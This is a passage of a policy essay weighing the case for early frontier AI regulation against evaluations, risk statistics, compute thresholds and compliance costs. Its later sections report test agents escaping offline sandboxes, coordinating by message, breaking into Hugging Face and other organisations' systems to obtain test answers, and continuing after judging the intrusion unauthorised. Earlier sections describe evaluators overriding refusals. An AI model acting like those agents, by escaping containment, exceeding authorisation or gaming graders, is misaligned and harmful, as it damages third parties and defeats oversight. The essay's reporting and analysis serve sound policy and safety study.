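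OpenAI also left image inputs and customers' own fine-tuning out of the study. Its weapons specialists judged what the model could do, but did not estimate how likely anyone was to misuse it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that taking part did not mean endorsing the company's plans, so the 50 experts' participation can't be counted as approval of the release.

ARC's testing team, which later became the separate organisation METR, closed one of these gaps within the year. For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), the team built four agents, which are programs that let a language model take actions on a computer. Two used the GPT-4 that OpenAI had released in March, one used an earlier version of GPT-4 and one used Anthropic's Claude. Each agent attempted 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a set of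 files to stealing a student's login details with a phishing email. (The student had consented.) When a model refused, the team rewrote its refusal as agreement and let it continue.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing task, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions but researched the wrong person, who shared the target's name. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were "far from capable" of surviving and spreading on their own. But they had not fine-tuned the models, and they expected that doing so could make the agents substantially more competent.

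Anthropic had the most to report on biology. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, published in July 2023, described more than 150 hours of work in which biosecurity experts questioned the company's model without the monitoring that protected the public version. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though infrequently in most areas. Anthropic thought a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work and make some new things possible, and judged these effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

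Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Senate much the same a day earlier. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he said that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably". The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported him as saying that AI was not yet capable of helping to build one. Anthropic kept the details secret because they were dangerous, and Amodei offered senators private briefings. Outsiders therefore had to rely on the word of the company selling the product for both the reassurance and the warning.

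By the end of 2023, there was good evidence that GPT-4 could not act on its own, and some evidence that it and its rivals would be of limited use to a weapon maker. Nobody had yet published a controlled measurement of uplift or shown what a determined effort to fine-tune the models could do. A careful official could have judged a catastrophe from these models unlikely, but could not have ruled it out.

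### What advocates believed at the time

In 2023 and early 2024, several advocates of strict rules said that existing models posed limited risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is among the groups most worried that future AI will escape human control. Yet in March 2024 it told the Commerce Department, in its *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC*, that current systems probably posed no catastrophic risk because they were not powerful enough. It also cited the value of open models to safety researchers as a reason to make current models more open. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) had described the risks of existing systems as "commensurate with other Internet technologies" and opposed licences and audits for models below a significant level of capability.

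Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who signed the pause letter, defended it against the charge of alarmism in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that the letter did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, and that such a claim would have been "technically wrong". But he considered it likely, and very dangerous, that people would do harm with "these tools and their descendants" in the coming years. That phrase covers both GPT-4 and later models without distinguishing between them.

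The Center for AI Policy took a more alarming line in public. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (October 2023) supported licences for models like GPT-4, arguing that advanced models were "already developing dangerous capabilities". Its examples included helping non-experts to cause pandemics and devising strategies for mass murder. Two months earlier, the organisation's staff had written on LessWrong that probably no current model could cause a catastrophe. Both statements can be true if "developing" means that the abilities were still immature. But a senator who read only the October text would have concluded that GPT-4 itself was a threat.

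Jeffrey Ladish went further and reportedly forecast billion-dollar damage from Llama 2, though his forecast may not have been typical. 1a3orn's essay, which also appeared on Ben's Bites (2024), reports that the head of another group, SaferAI, was content with open release of models up to roughly the level of the first LLaMA. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral about open weights.

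The defense that nobody could have known in 2023 works better for some of these people than for others. MIRI said that current models were probably safe but that nobody could vouch for the next ones, so it would have expected GPT-4 to prove harmless. The Center for AI Policy and Ladish made positive claims about danger. They cannot defend those claims by saying that nobody knew, because they wrote as though they knew, or at least had good grounds for a forecast. A single outcome doesn't refute a probabilistic forecast, but anyone predicting Llama 2's effects after March 2023 could have read that experts had found GPT-4, a stronger model, to be of limited use to attackers.

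Senators Blumenthal and Hawley were more careful in June 2023, when they wrote to Meta about the leak of the first LLaMA. The *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (2023) from Senator Hawley's office said that the model's spread "raises serious questions about the potential for misuse or abuse". It was reasonable to ask questions when they didn't know whether the model was safe. But three months later the senators proposed to license GPT-4, which required more justification than unanswered questions.

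MIRI's candour also creates a problem for defenders of the early proposals. They cannot consistently say both that the rules spared existing models because those models were plainly too weak to be dangerous and that nobody could tell whether they were dangerous. The consistent position is that informed people thought the models of 2023 were probably safe, could not be certain, and had no way to test the models of 2025.

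### Forecasts with dates

Some advocates said when they expected the danger to arrive, which makes it possible to check them.

| Forecast | Made in | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: a substantial risk that AI can fill in every missing step for a large biological attack, if developers add no safeguards | July 2023 | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Anthropic: risks of biological misuse may become real, if developers do not reduce them | July 2023 | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
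| Center for AI Policy: runaway AI progress could pose catastrophic risks | October 2023 | Within 3 to 10 years |
| Kinniment and colleagues: tests of current models cannot rule out agents that replicate on their own | December 2023 | The next generation of models |
| MIRI: the public may be able to download models as good as the closed ones of the time | March 2024 | By early 2026 |

Amodei explained his timing with a rough calculation. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, the chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and better methods doubled the value of each operation every year. Multiplying the three, as he did, gives growth of about 5.7-fold a year at the slow end and 20-fold at the fast end. Kinniment and colleagues used "next generation" to mean models with about 100 times the effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for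 better methods. At Amodei's rates, that increase would take about 18 to 32 months, so the two forecasts cover roughly the same period.

Amodei therefore urged senators to write policy for the technology that would exist in two or three years. This was the original form of the successor reply, and it included a date. His forecast was about what models would be able to do without safeguards, so the absence of an attack could not refute it, but tests of the later models could.

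### How little a quiet record proves

The record since GPT-4's release is weak evidence about the risk of rare events, including biological attacks. Opponents of early frontier AI rules often treat that record as settling whether the models were safe.

Suppose that catastrophes happen at random, at an average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a quiet record is the one at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

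e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

If no catastrophe occurs in n years, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. After three years without a catastrophe, the bound is one a year. Those three years therefore don't rule out an average of one every 18 months, which would be frightening. The people who had to decide knew even less. When Biden signed his order, GPT-4 had been public for 230 days, and the lack of catastrophes ruled out only rates above about five a year. At Newsom's veto, 18 months after the release, it ruled out only rates above about two a year.

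The large number of people who used these models does not lower the bound for society, though an opponent might argue that it gives the record far more than three trials. With N users over T years, the bound for each user is only 3 ÷ (N × T) a year, but the bound for society is N times as large, which is again 3 ÷ T.

People rarely start from no opinion, so it is also useful to ask how far the record should change a belief. Take someone who thinks it equally likely that the models pose no risk of catastrophe and that they pose a 5 percent risk each year. If the risk is real, the chance of three quiet years is 0.95³, or about 86 percent. If there is no risk, it is 100 percent. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the risk is real:

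(0.5 × 0.95³) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.46

Three years of quiet have moved this person from 50 percent to 46. It would take about 57 such years to bring the figure down to 5 percent. The result depends on how large a risk the person had in mind:

| Suspected yearly risk | Chance of three quiet years if the risk is real | Belief that it is real, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 49% |
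| 5% | 86% | 46% |
| 20% | 51% | 34% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 11% |

The absence of a catastrophe is therefore good evidence against predictions of one within months, but it does little to rule out a small yearly chance of one. The calculation doesn't support the fear of that smaller risk either. A sceptic who began with a 1 percent belief in the 5 percent risk should still hold almost exactly the same belief.

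The arithmetic assumes that the risk stays constant and that people would notice a catastrophe and connect it to a model. If they might miss one, the record is even weaker evidence that the models were safe.

### Why tests say more

A year can pass without harm because the model is useless to attackers, because nobody tried to misuse it, or because someone tried and failed for another reason, such as a lack of equipment. A tester removes most of that uncertainty by making the attempt. Kinniment and colleagues gave each agent the goal, the tools and, where needed, an email or cloud computing account, and overrode its refusals, so the results depended on whether the model could do the work.

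The researchers also chose tasks that were easier than the dangerous ability in question, which was surviving and spreading without help. They were fairly confident that any agent with that ability would manage most or all of the 12 tasks, so an agent that fails them is very unlikely to have it.

A good test can provide much stronger evidence of safety than a year without harm. Suppose that a model poses a 5 percent yearly risk of harm only if it has a certain dangerous ability, and that a good test would detect that ability nine times out of ten. If the test doesn't detect it, a 50 percent belief that the model has the ability drops to about 9 percent. It would take about 45 years without harm to lower that belief as much.

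Testers can also repeat a trial, which nobody can do with history. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, which followed GPT-4 in 2024, never completed the autonomous replication tasks in 100 trials. By the rule of three, this puts its success rate below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. That limit applies only to those tasks and the tools OpenAI supplied, and it is less certain if the same obstacle stopped the model every time. The model did complete some of the steps, and such partial success gives an early warning that a list of disasters cannot.

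A test that finds no dangerous ability is weaker evidence of safety if the testers did not bring out everything the model could do. Someone may later get more from the model with a better prompt, better tools or fine-tuning. In the GPT-4 tests, one chemist linked the model to a literature search, a synthesis planner and a chemical catalogue, and it used them to find substitutes for a leukaemia drug that anyone with a suitable delivery address could order. OpenAI noted that the same method might find substitutes for dangerous compounds. MIRI also worried that later models may behave differently if they can detect that they are being tested, and cited an early sign of such awareness in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

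For these reasons, tests could support a judgement that GPT-4 was probably safe, but could not guarantee it. They were still the main source of knowledge about its safety, and much of that knowledge was available in 2023. The years since then without serious incidents, which opponents of the rules cite as their main evidence, have added rather little. This weakens that evidence and also the claim that the models' harmlessness was discovered only afterwards.

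### Ignorance and GPT-2

If a government may restrict a model because nobody can prove it safe, it may restrict every model. MIRI itself wrote that no method existed for ruling out dangerous capabilities, even after training. A rule that applies until someone removes all doubt would therefore never end, and opponents can fairly ask what would have satisfied its supporters.

Critics of early rules can point to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released progressively larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 now looks so weak that the caution seems almost comic. A law based on that caution would have regulated a harmless system, on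 the same argument from ignorance that people made about GPT-4 four years later.

GPT-2 is a better argument against permanent restrictions than against a pause for inspection. One company voluntarily delayed one model for nine months, and each stage of the release gave it a chance to look for misuse before the next. The evidence it gathered helped the company decide when to end the delay.

GPT-2's staged release also shows how hard it is for one developer to hold a model back. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane argues that staged release depends on coordination. An undergraduate set out to reproduce GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding it, and others eventually replicated it.

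Regulators also didn't know what effects regulation would have. Howard, who feared that strict rules would concentrate power, pointed out that large differences in power have historically led to violence and the subjection of whole societies. His fear was as speculative in 2023 as the fear of engineered pandemics. Anyone who wanted to guard against every disaster they couldn't rule out would have to both impose the rules and reject them. Because ignorance alone can't settle whether to regulate, lawmakers have to estimate how likely each danger is and weigh a rule's drawbacks against its expected benefit.

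Some of the advocates accepted this. In the white paper, Anderljung and colleagues warned against both stifling innovation through overregulation and moving too slowly.

### What a regulator could fairly have demanded

No developer could have proved that nobody would ever misuse its model. According to 1a3orn, The Future Society nevertheless wanted providers to ensure "Absolute Trustworthiness". MIRI's standard was more precise but hardly easier to meet. Developers would have had to show with scientific rigour that their tests had brought out a model's full abilities, that the test tasks measured the dangerous abilities they were meant to measure, and that the list of dangers was complete. MIRI wrote that the science needed to show this did not exist. Until it does, a rule that requires it is a ban, and supporters of the rule should defend it as a ban.

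Amodei's proposal to the Senate took a middle position. He wanted new models to pass safety tests during training and again before release, with priority given to national security risks. He admitted that the science of testing was at an early stage, that it was hard to discover all of a model's bad behaviour without releasing the model to the public, and that strict standards might slow AI development substantially.

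A regulator could have asked for less than this and still learned a good deal. Testers were already using, or proposing, all of these methods in 2023:

- Tests of the version that the developer means to release. ARC had only earlier ones.
- Tests with the refusals overridden and after some fine-tuning, above all for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads them can do the same.
- A comparison with what people can achieve using a search engine. Anthropic called this a very important experiment to repeat with each new generation.
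- Outside testers, who report to the government in confidence where the details are dangerous.
- A plain list of what nobody has tested, and new tests when the developer adds tools or learns of abilities that it had missed.

Judging a model safe does not require certainty. Under a workable standard for misuse that MIRI described, a model may count as safe if a capable evaluator cannot get meaningful help from it with a dangerous task and has good reason to think they have drawn out its full abilities. GPT-4 would probably have passed a reasonable version of that test, despite the hours it saved researchers. Llama 2 would very likely have passed too, since it was weaker, although its testers would have had to fine-tune it first. Neither release would have had to wait for evidence from years of harmless use, and the test results would have given officials a baseline for judging the next generation.

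## Did the successor models prove dangerous?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during a test, something GPT-4 almost certainly could not have done. The successors of the 2023-era models therefore became more dangerous. But none of the incidents described below came close to a critical harm as SB 1047 defined it, or involved Grok 3, the first model known to exceed the bill's compute threshold.

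### The first models above 10^26 FLOP

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. It is the earliest model above the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the threshold. At the price Jack Clark suggested in 2024, about $70 million for 10^26 operations, that compute would have cost about $320 million, so Grok 3 would also have met SB 1047's cost condition. It came out seven months after Llama 3.1 405B, slightly sooner than the growth rate cited by Anderljung and Korinek would imply.

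OpenAI released GPT-4.5 later the same month, and Epoch AI's figures for it disagree. One estimate, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, works backwards from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically achieve around 40 percent of that in training. The low end of the range then gives:

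40,000 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) × (0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The high end of the estimate for GPT-4.5's training compute is 5.7 × 10^26 operations. At Epoch AI's range of chip rental prices, the computing would have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. SB 1047 would therefore probably have covered the model.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
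| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 from test scores; 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 from chips | Probably |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than about 6 × 10^25 | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26, but possibly as low as 5 × 10^25 | Uncertain |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Uncertain |

Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 are the opponents' best evidence. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, their developers would probably have had to write safety protocols, test for critical harms and hire auditors. Neither model played a part in the incidents of 2026 described below. However, their record has the same limits as GPT-4's. By the rule of three, even a record of no catastrophes from February 2025 to December 2026 would rule out only rates above about 1.7 catastrophes a year.

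Training compute also became a worse guide to ability around the time the first models crossed the threshold. Developers first train a model to predict text (pre-training) and then refine it for particular kinds of work (post-training). Around September 2024, researchers made post-training much more productive by teaching models to reason through problems step by step. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), these methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI used them to make GPT-5, which is better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks and took less compute to train.

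Very large training runs also tie up chips that companies need for customers and experiments. Drawing on figures from a researcher at Epoch AI, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would probably have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. So for a while, some of the most capable models fell below a threshold that less capable ones exceeded.

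### Stricter safeguards from 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections than any earlier model, under a standard called ASL-3. Under the older standard, it had trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had guarded their weights against opportunistic thieves. It designed ASL-3 to withstand sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, released three months earlier, had not needed ASL-3. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed it, but could no longer show that the model was far enough below the danger level. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the older standard.

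OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and run code for its user, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. By OpenAI's definition, a model at that level could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could do so, and described the classification as precautionary. It gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same classification the following month. By August 2026, OpenAI was treating new versions of its GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity as well.

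A precautionary label does not prove that a model is dangerous. But in January 2024 OpenAI could say that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift, even without its usual refusals. By mid-2025 neither company could confidently say that its best model was too weak to help someone make a weapon, so the case for releasing it depended on refusals, monitoring and security. If nobody has made a weapon with these models since, the safeguards may be part of the reason, though the companies adopted them under their own policies and not because SB 1047 required it.

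SB 1047 would have covered Grok 3 but probably not ChatGPT agent, the first product that OpenAI thought might help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) places the underlying model in the same family as o3, which was trained with less than about three times GPT-4's compute. The comparable-performance clause that the legislature deleted might have covered ChatGPT agent.

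### Finding and exploiting software flaws

The clearest measurements of rising danger come from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners, including Apple and Goldman Sachs. Tom's Hardware reported that Mythos found software flaws faster than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and that Anthropic had restricted access allegedly because of the model's skill at exploiting them.

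Researchers at four institutions, including the University of California, Berkeley, published a test of this skill in May. It is called ExploitGym and consists of 898 tasks based on real flaws in widely used software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model learns of a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the results:

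| Model | Tasks solved | Share of 898 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% |
| Each of the others tested | Fewer than 15 | Under 1.7% |

OpenAI's outside experts had found GPT-4 poor at this kind of work. In 2024, Dean Ball thought it plausible that models might go from very little dangerous ability to a great deal in one step, and the gap between the best models and the rest fits that view. Progress was uneven, since Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6. The researchers ran the test under controlled conditions, so the scores don't show how often an attack on a well-defended company would succeed.

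Anthropic's restriction on Mythos failed almost at once. A worker at one of the company's contractors got into the model's protected environment and let a small group of colleagues use it. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that this happened within days of the limited release. The known consequences were slight because the group reportedly chose not to use Mythos for cybersecurity work.

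### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they got onto the internet, left messages for one another and searched other companies' computers for the test answers. They reached Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, and ran their own code on dozens of its servers over several days. Most of this activity came from a research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release.

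Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of the evaluation group's staff and a contractor for the safety laboratory Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, told Axios that the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers.

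OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Many already had the right answer but believed that the grader would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the further intrusion did not raise their scores.

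The agents obtained what OpenAI called limited private data, along with login credentials, including some for Hugging Face's internal messaging. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials. It reported the break-in to the police before anyone knew that OpenAI was the source.

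OpenAI's agents also harmed the company itself by taking full control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI delayed training its most advanced models while it investigated, and it reported no effect on customer data.

Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also used a system at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that its platform "was not compromised in any way" and that a customer had left a system open to anyone on the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed another escape the day before it admitted its part in the break-in. A model awaiting release had got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

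#### Anthropic's three cases

The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest of these runs dated from April.

Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, reasoning that the site must be part of a simulation. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

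| Incident | What the agents reached | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Hugging Face, a Modal customer's system and OpenAI's own research computers | Limited private data and credentials taken; machines rebuilt; training delayed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's working systems | Credentials taken; access to several hundred rows of a database |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 computers that ran its software, which stayed online for about an hour | Credentials of a security company taken and used |
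| Anthropic's research model | One company's web application | Unauthorised access |

Anthropic sees its cases as operational failures more than alignment failures, because the models were attempting their assigned task and mostly misunderstood where they were. OpenAI calls its agents' behaviour misaligned. The agents' written reasoning supports that, since one noted that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised and others followed the plan anyway. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports a calmer view, that the agent pursued its assigned goal much further than the researchers intended but had not gone rogue. The damage to Hugging Face was about the same under either interpretation.

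### Has anything reached SB 1047's level of harm?

The break-in at Hugging Face resembles one kind of critical harm in SB 1047, a serious crime by a model acting largely on its own. But stolen credentials, copied test data and a few days of rebuilding fall far short of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Nobody was reported hurt in any of these incidents.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not think the break-in met the reporting threshold even in its weaker law, SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, observed that the break-in would not have triggered a report under Illinois or New York law either, although AEI noted that OpenAI had called it the first genuine AI safety incident.

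It is harder to say whether the incident was a near miss. The agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, and many developers download software from the site. An attacker who wanted to do damage could have tried to tamper with those downloads. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the downloads. Their limited aims may have done as much as any defence to keep the damage small. But nobody has shown that the same access could have led to $500 million of losses, so calling the incident a narrowly avoided catastrophe would be an exaggeration.

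The evidence of actual harm is even weaker for biological weapons than for computer intrusion, where models have demonstrated the ability and some modest harm has occurred. The 2025 classifications concern a suspected ability to help someone with such weapons, which two developers could not rule out. Neither company described an attempted attack when it announced them.

### How the forecasts of 2023 turned out

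| Forecast | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic: without safeguards, a serious risk of biological misuse by mid-2025 to mid-2026 | From mid-2025 two leading developers could not rule out the ability, but had not confirmed it |
| Kinniment and colleagues: tests of 2023 models cannot show that the next generation will be unable to replicate on its own | Agents took control of other organisations' computers, but surviving and spreading unaided is a harder task |
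| MIRI: by early 2026 the public may be able to download models as good as the closed ones of March 2024 | Correct |
| Center for AI Policy: runaway AI progress could pose catastrophic risks within 3 to 10 years | Too early to judge, since the period began in October 2026 |

Amodei's timing holds up well. He spoke to the Senate in July 2023, and 22 months later his own company adopted stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out the danger. This does not fully confirm his forecast, partly because his company made the assessment itself and partly because the results that led to the new safeguards left the question open.

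MIRI's forecast is easier to check. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that models with public weights were only months behind the best closed ones. If they are right, the open models of early 2026 were well ahead of any model available in March 2024.

The first incidents were a series of break-ins by agents that a developer was testing, and none of these forecasts described them. This partly supports Paul Ohm's view that early laws would prepare for the wrong danger. But the criticism applies less to SB 1047 than to the forecasts, because the bill's list of critical harms included both cyberattacks and crimes by models acting largely on their own.

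### Defenders with the same tools

Sceptics can find support in Hugging Face's response to the intrusion. The company detected it with the help of AI, then used AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that usually takes days, it said. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers.

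Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Willison likewise thought the episode made the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was making software harder to secure. The company was more careful, and wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The experience does show that a safeguard can reduce security as well as convenience, a possibility the 2023 proposals rarely considered.

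Kapoor and Narayanan point out that computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, several times the $500 million figure in SB 1047, and that society responded with better software and faster repairs, without restricting access to computers. In their view, even an AI-assisted attack that caused more than $500 million in damage would not by itself justify restricting models. Their argument therefore does not depend on models having proved harmless, and the incidents of 2026 weaken it less than they weaken the claim that advanced models are safe.

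OpenAI drew the opposite lesson and called the break-in a "warning shot". Its own slow response supports that reading. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the later security alerts did not grasp what this meant. The company connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case, and neither of the two affected organisations it managed to contact had noticed anything. If AI companies and their victims are this slow, the argument that defenders will benefit from the same tools is hard to apply to a school or a small hospital.

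All of these models ran without the full protections their makers put on released products. Anthropic says those protections would have blocked what its models did. But people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon.

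## What would the rules have cost?

The Biden order's reporting requirement would have taken each large AI company a few hundred hours a year, according to the official estimate. Licensing could have delayed every new model for months, and a rule that stopped Meta from releasing Llama 2's weights would have denied the model to everyone who built on it. The argument's third premise, that the rules would have been burdensome, is therefore weak for the mildest rules and much stronger for licensing and limits on open weights.

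### Reporting and safety plans

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the Biden order. Every quarter, companies would have had to tell the department about any training run above 10^26 operations they planned for the next six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days. The department estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that this would take 5,000 hours a year across the industry. It thought between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, all well-resourced technology firms.

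In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart, an economic policy researcher at AEI, divided the hours among 15 companies and got 333 each. He suspects the true figure is higher. Three trade groups told the department the same, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each firm. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and they estimated 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for the first year. He offers these only as a rough check. Official paperwork estimates are unreliable in both directions, since federal auditors found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

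Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for a safety plan like the one in SB 1047, but we can make a rough budget. Suppose a developer trains one large model a year and assigns ten people to the plan full time. Average pay in the industry category that includes OpenAI and Anthropic was $215,968 in California in 2023, according to Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a study that opposed the bill. The RAND experiment on biological attacks, in which 36 people worked up to 80 hours each, is a rough guide to the scale of testing. Rinehart cites market rates of $148 an hour for security consultants and $395 for contract engineers. The length of the audit below is a guess.

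| Duty | Assumption | Cost | Share of a $100 million training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting, official estimate | 333 hours at a lawyer's wage of $100.61 | $34,000 | 0.03% |
| Reporting, highest chatbot estimate | 1,140 hours at $395 | $450,000 | 0.5% |
| Reporting, executive's upper estimate | As stated | $815,500 | 0.8% |
| Safety plan: staff | Ten people at $215,968 | $2.2 million | 2.2% |
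| Safety plan: one study the size of RAND's | 2,880 hours at $148 | $0.4 million | 0.4% |
| Safety plan: the same study with ten times as many teams | 28,800 hours at $148 | $4.3 million | 4.3% |
| Safety plan: outside audit | 2,000 hours at $395 | $0.8 million | 0.8% |

The plan, the smaller study and the audit would together cost about $3.4 million, or 3.4 percent of the cost of training the cheapest model that SB 1047 could have covered. With the larger study, which could detect much smaller effects, the total would be about $7.2 million, or 7.2 percent. For a model like Grok 3, with an estimated $320 million of computing, the shares would be roughly 1 and 2 percent.

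The budget leaves out some expensive items, including safeguards, the ability to shut a model down and protection of the weights against theft. A company has its own reasons to protect something that cost $100 million to make, so it is hard to say how much of this spending a law would have added. The same is true of testing, since many leading developers were already doing similar work, according to the bill's supporters in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* Compliance costs may also fall, because future AI systems could do many of the tasks cheaply and on their own, as *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* points out.

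### What opponents of SB 1047 predicted

In its official analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's requirements "not onerous". It said the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement", and that the bill would not impose exorbitant costs on startups. Two months later, Encina Advisors concluded that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close or leave the state.

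Encina Advisors did not estimate the cost of complying. It said the loss was difficult to quantify and instead described what California could lose, such as 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies on a Forbes list. It also counted $1.86 billion in state income tax, but that came from all 111,259 people who worked in physical, engineering and life-science research, most of whom would never have trained a covered model. These figures show how much was at stake if companies left, but they are not evidence that a safety plan costing a few million dollars would have made them leave.

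The study predicted an exodus mainly because of legal uncertainty. It asked, for example, whether researchers' salaries and the price of data would count towards the $100 million condition. The June text had already settled this by counting only computing, at the average market price. It was harder to say which computing counted. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should include computing from a failed run that it had to restart, or computing used to generate training data. They expect companies to keep their models just under any threshold, and regulators to respond with audits that burden companies without making anyone safer.

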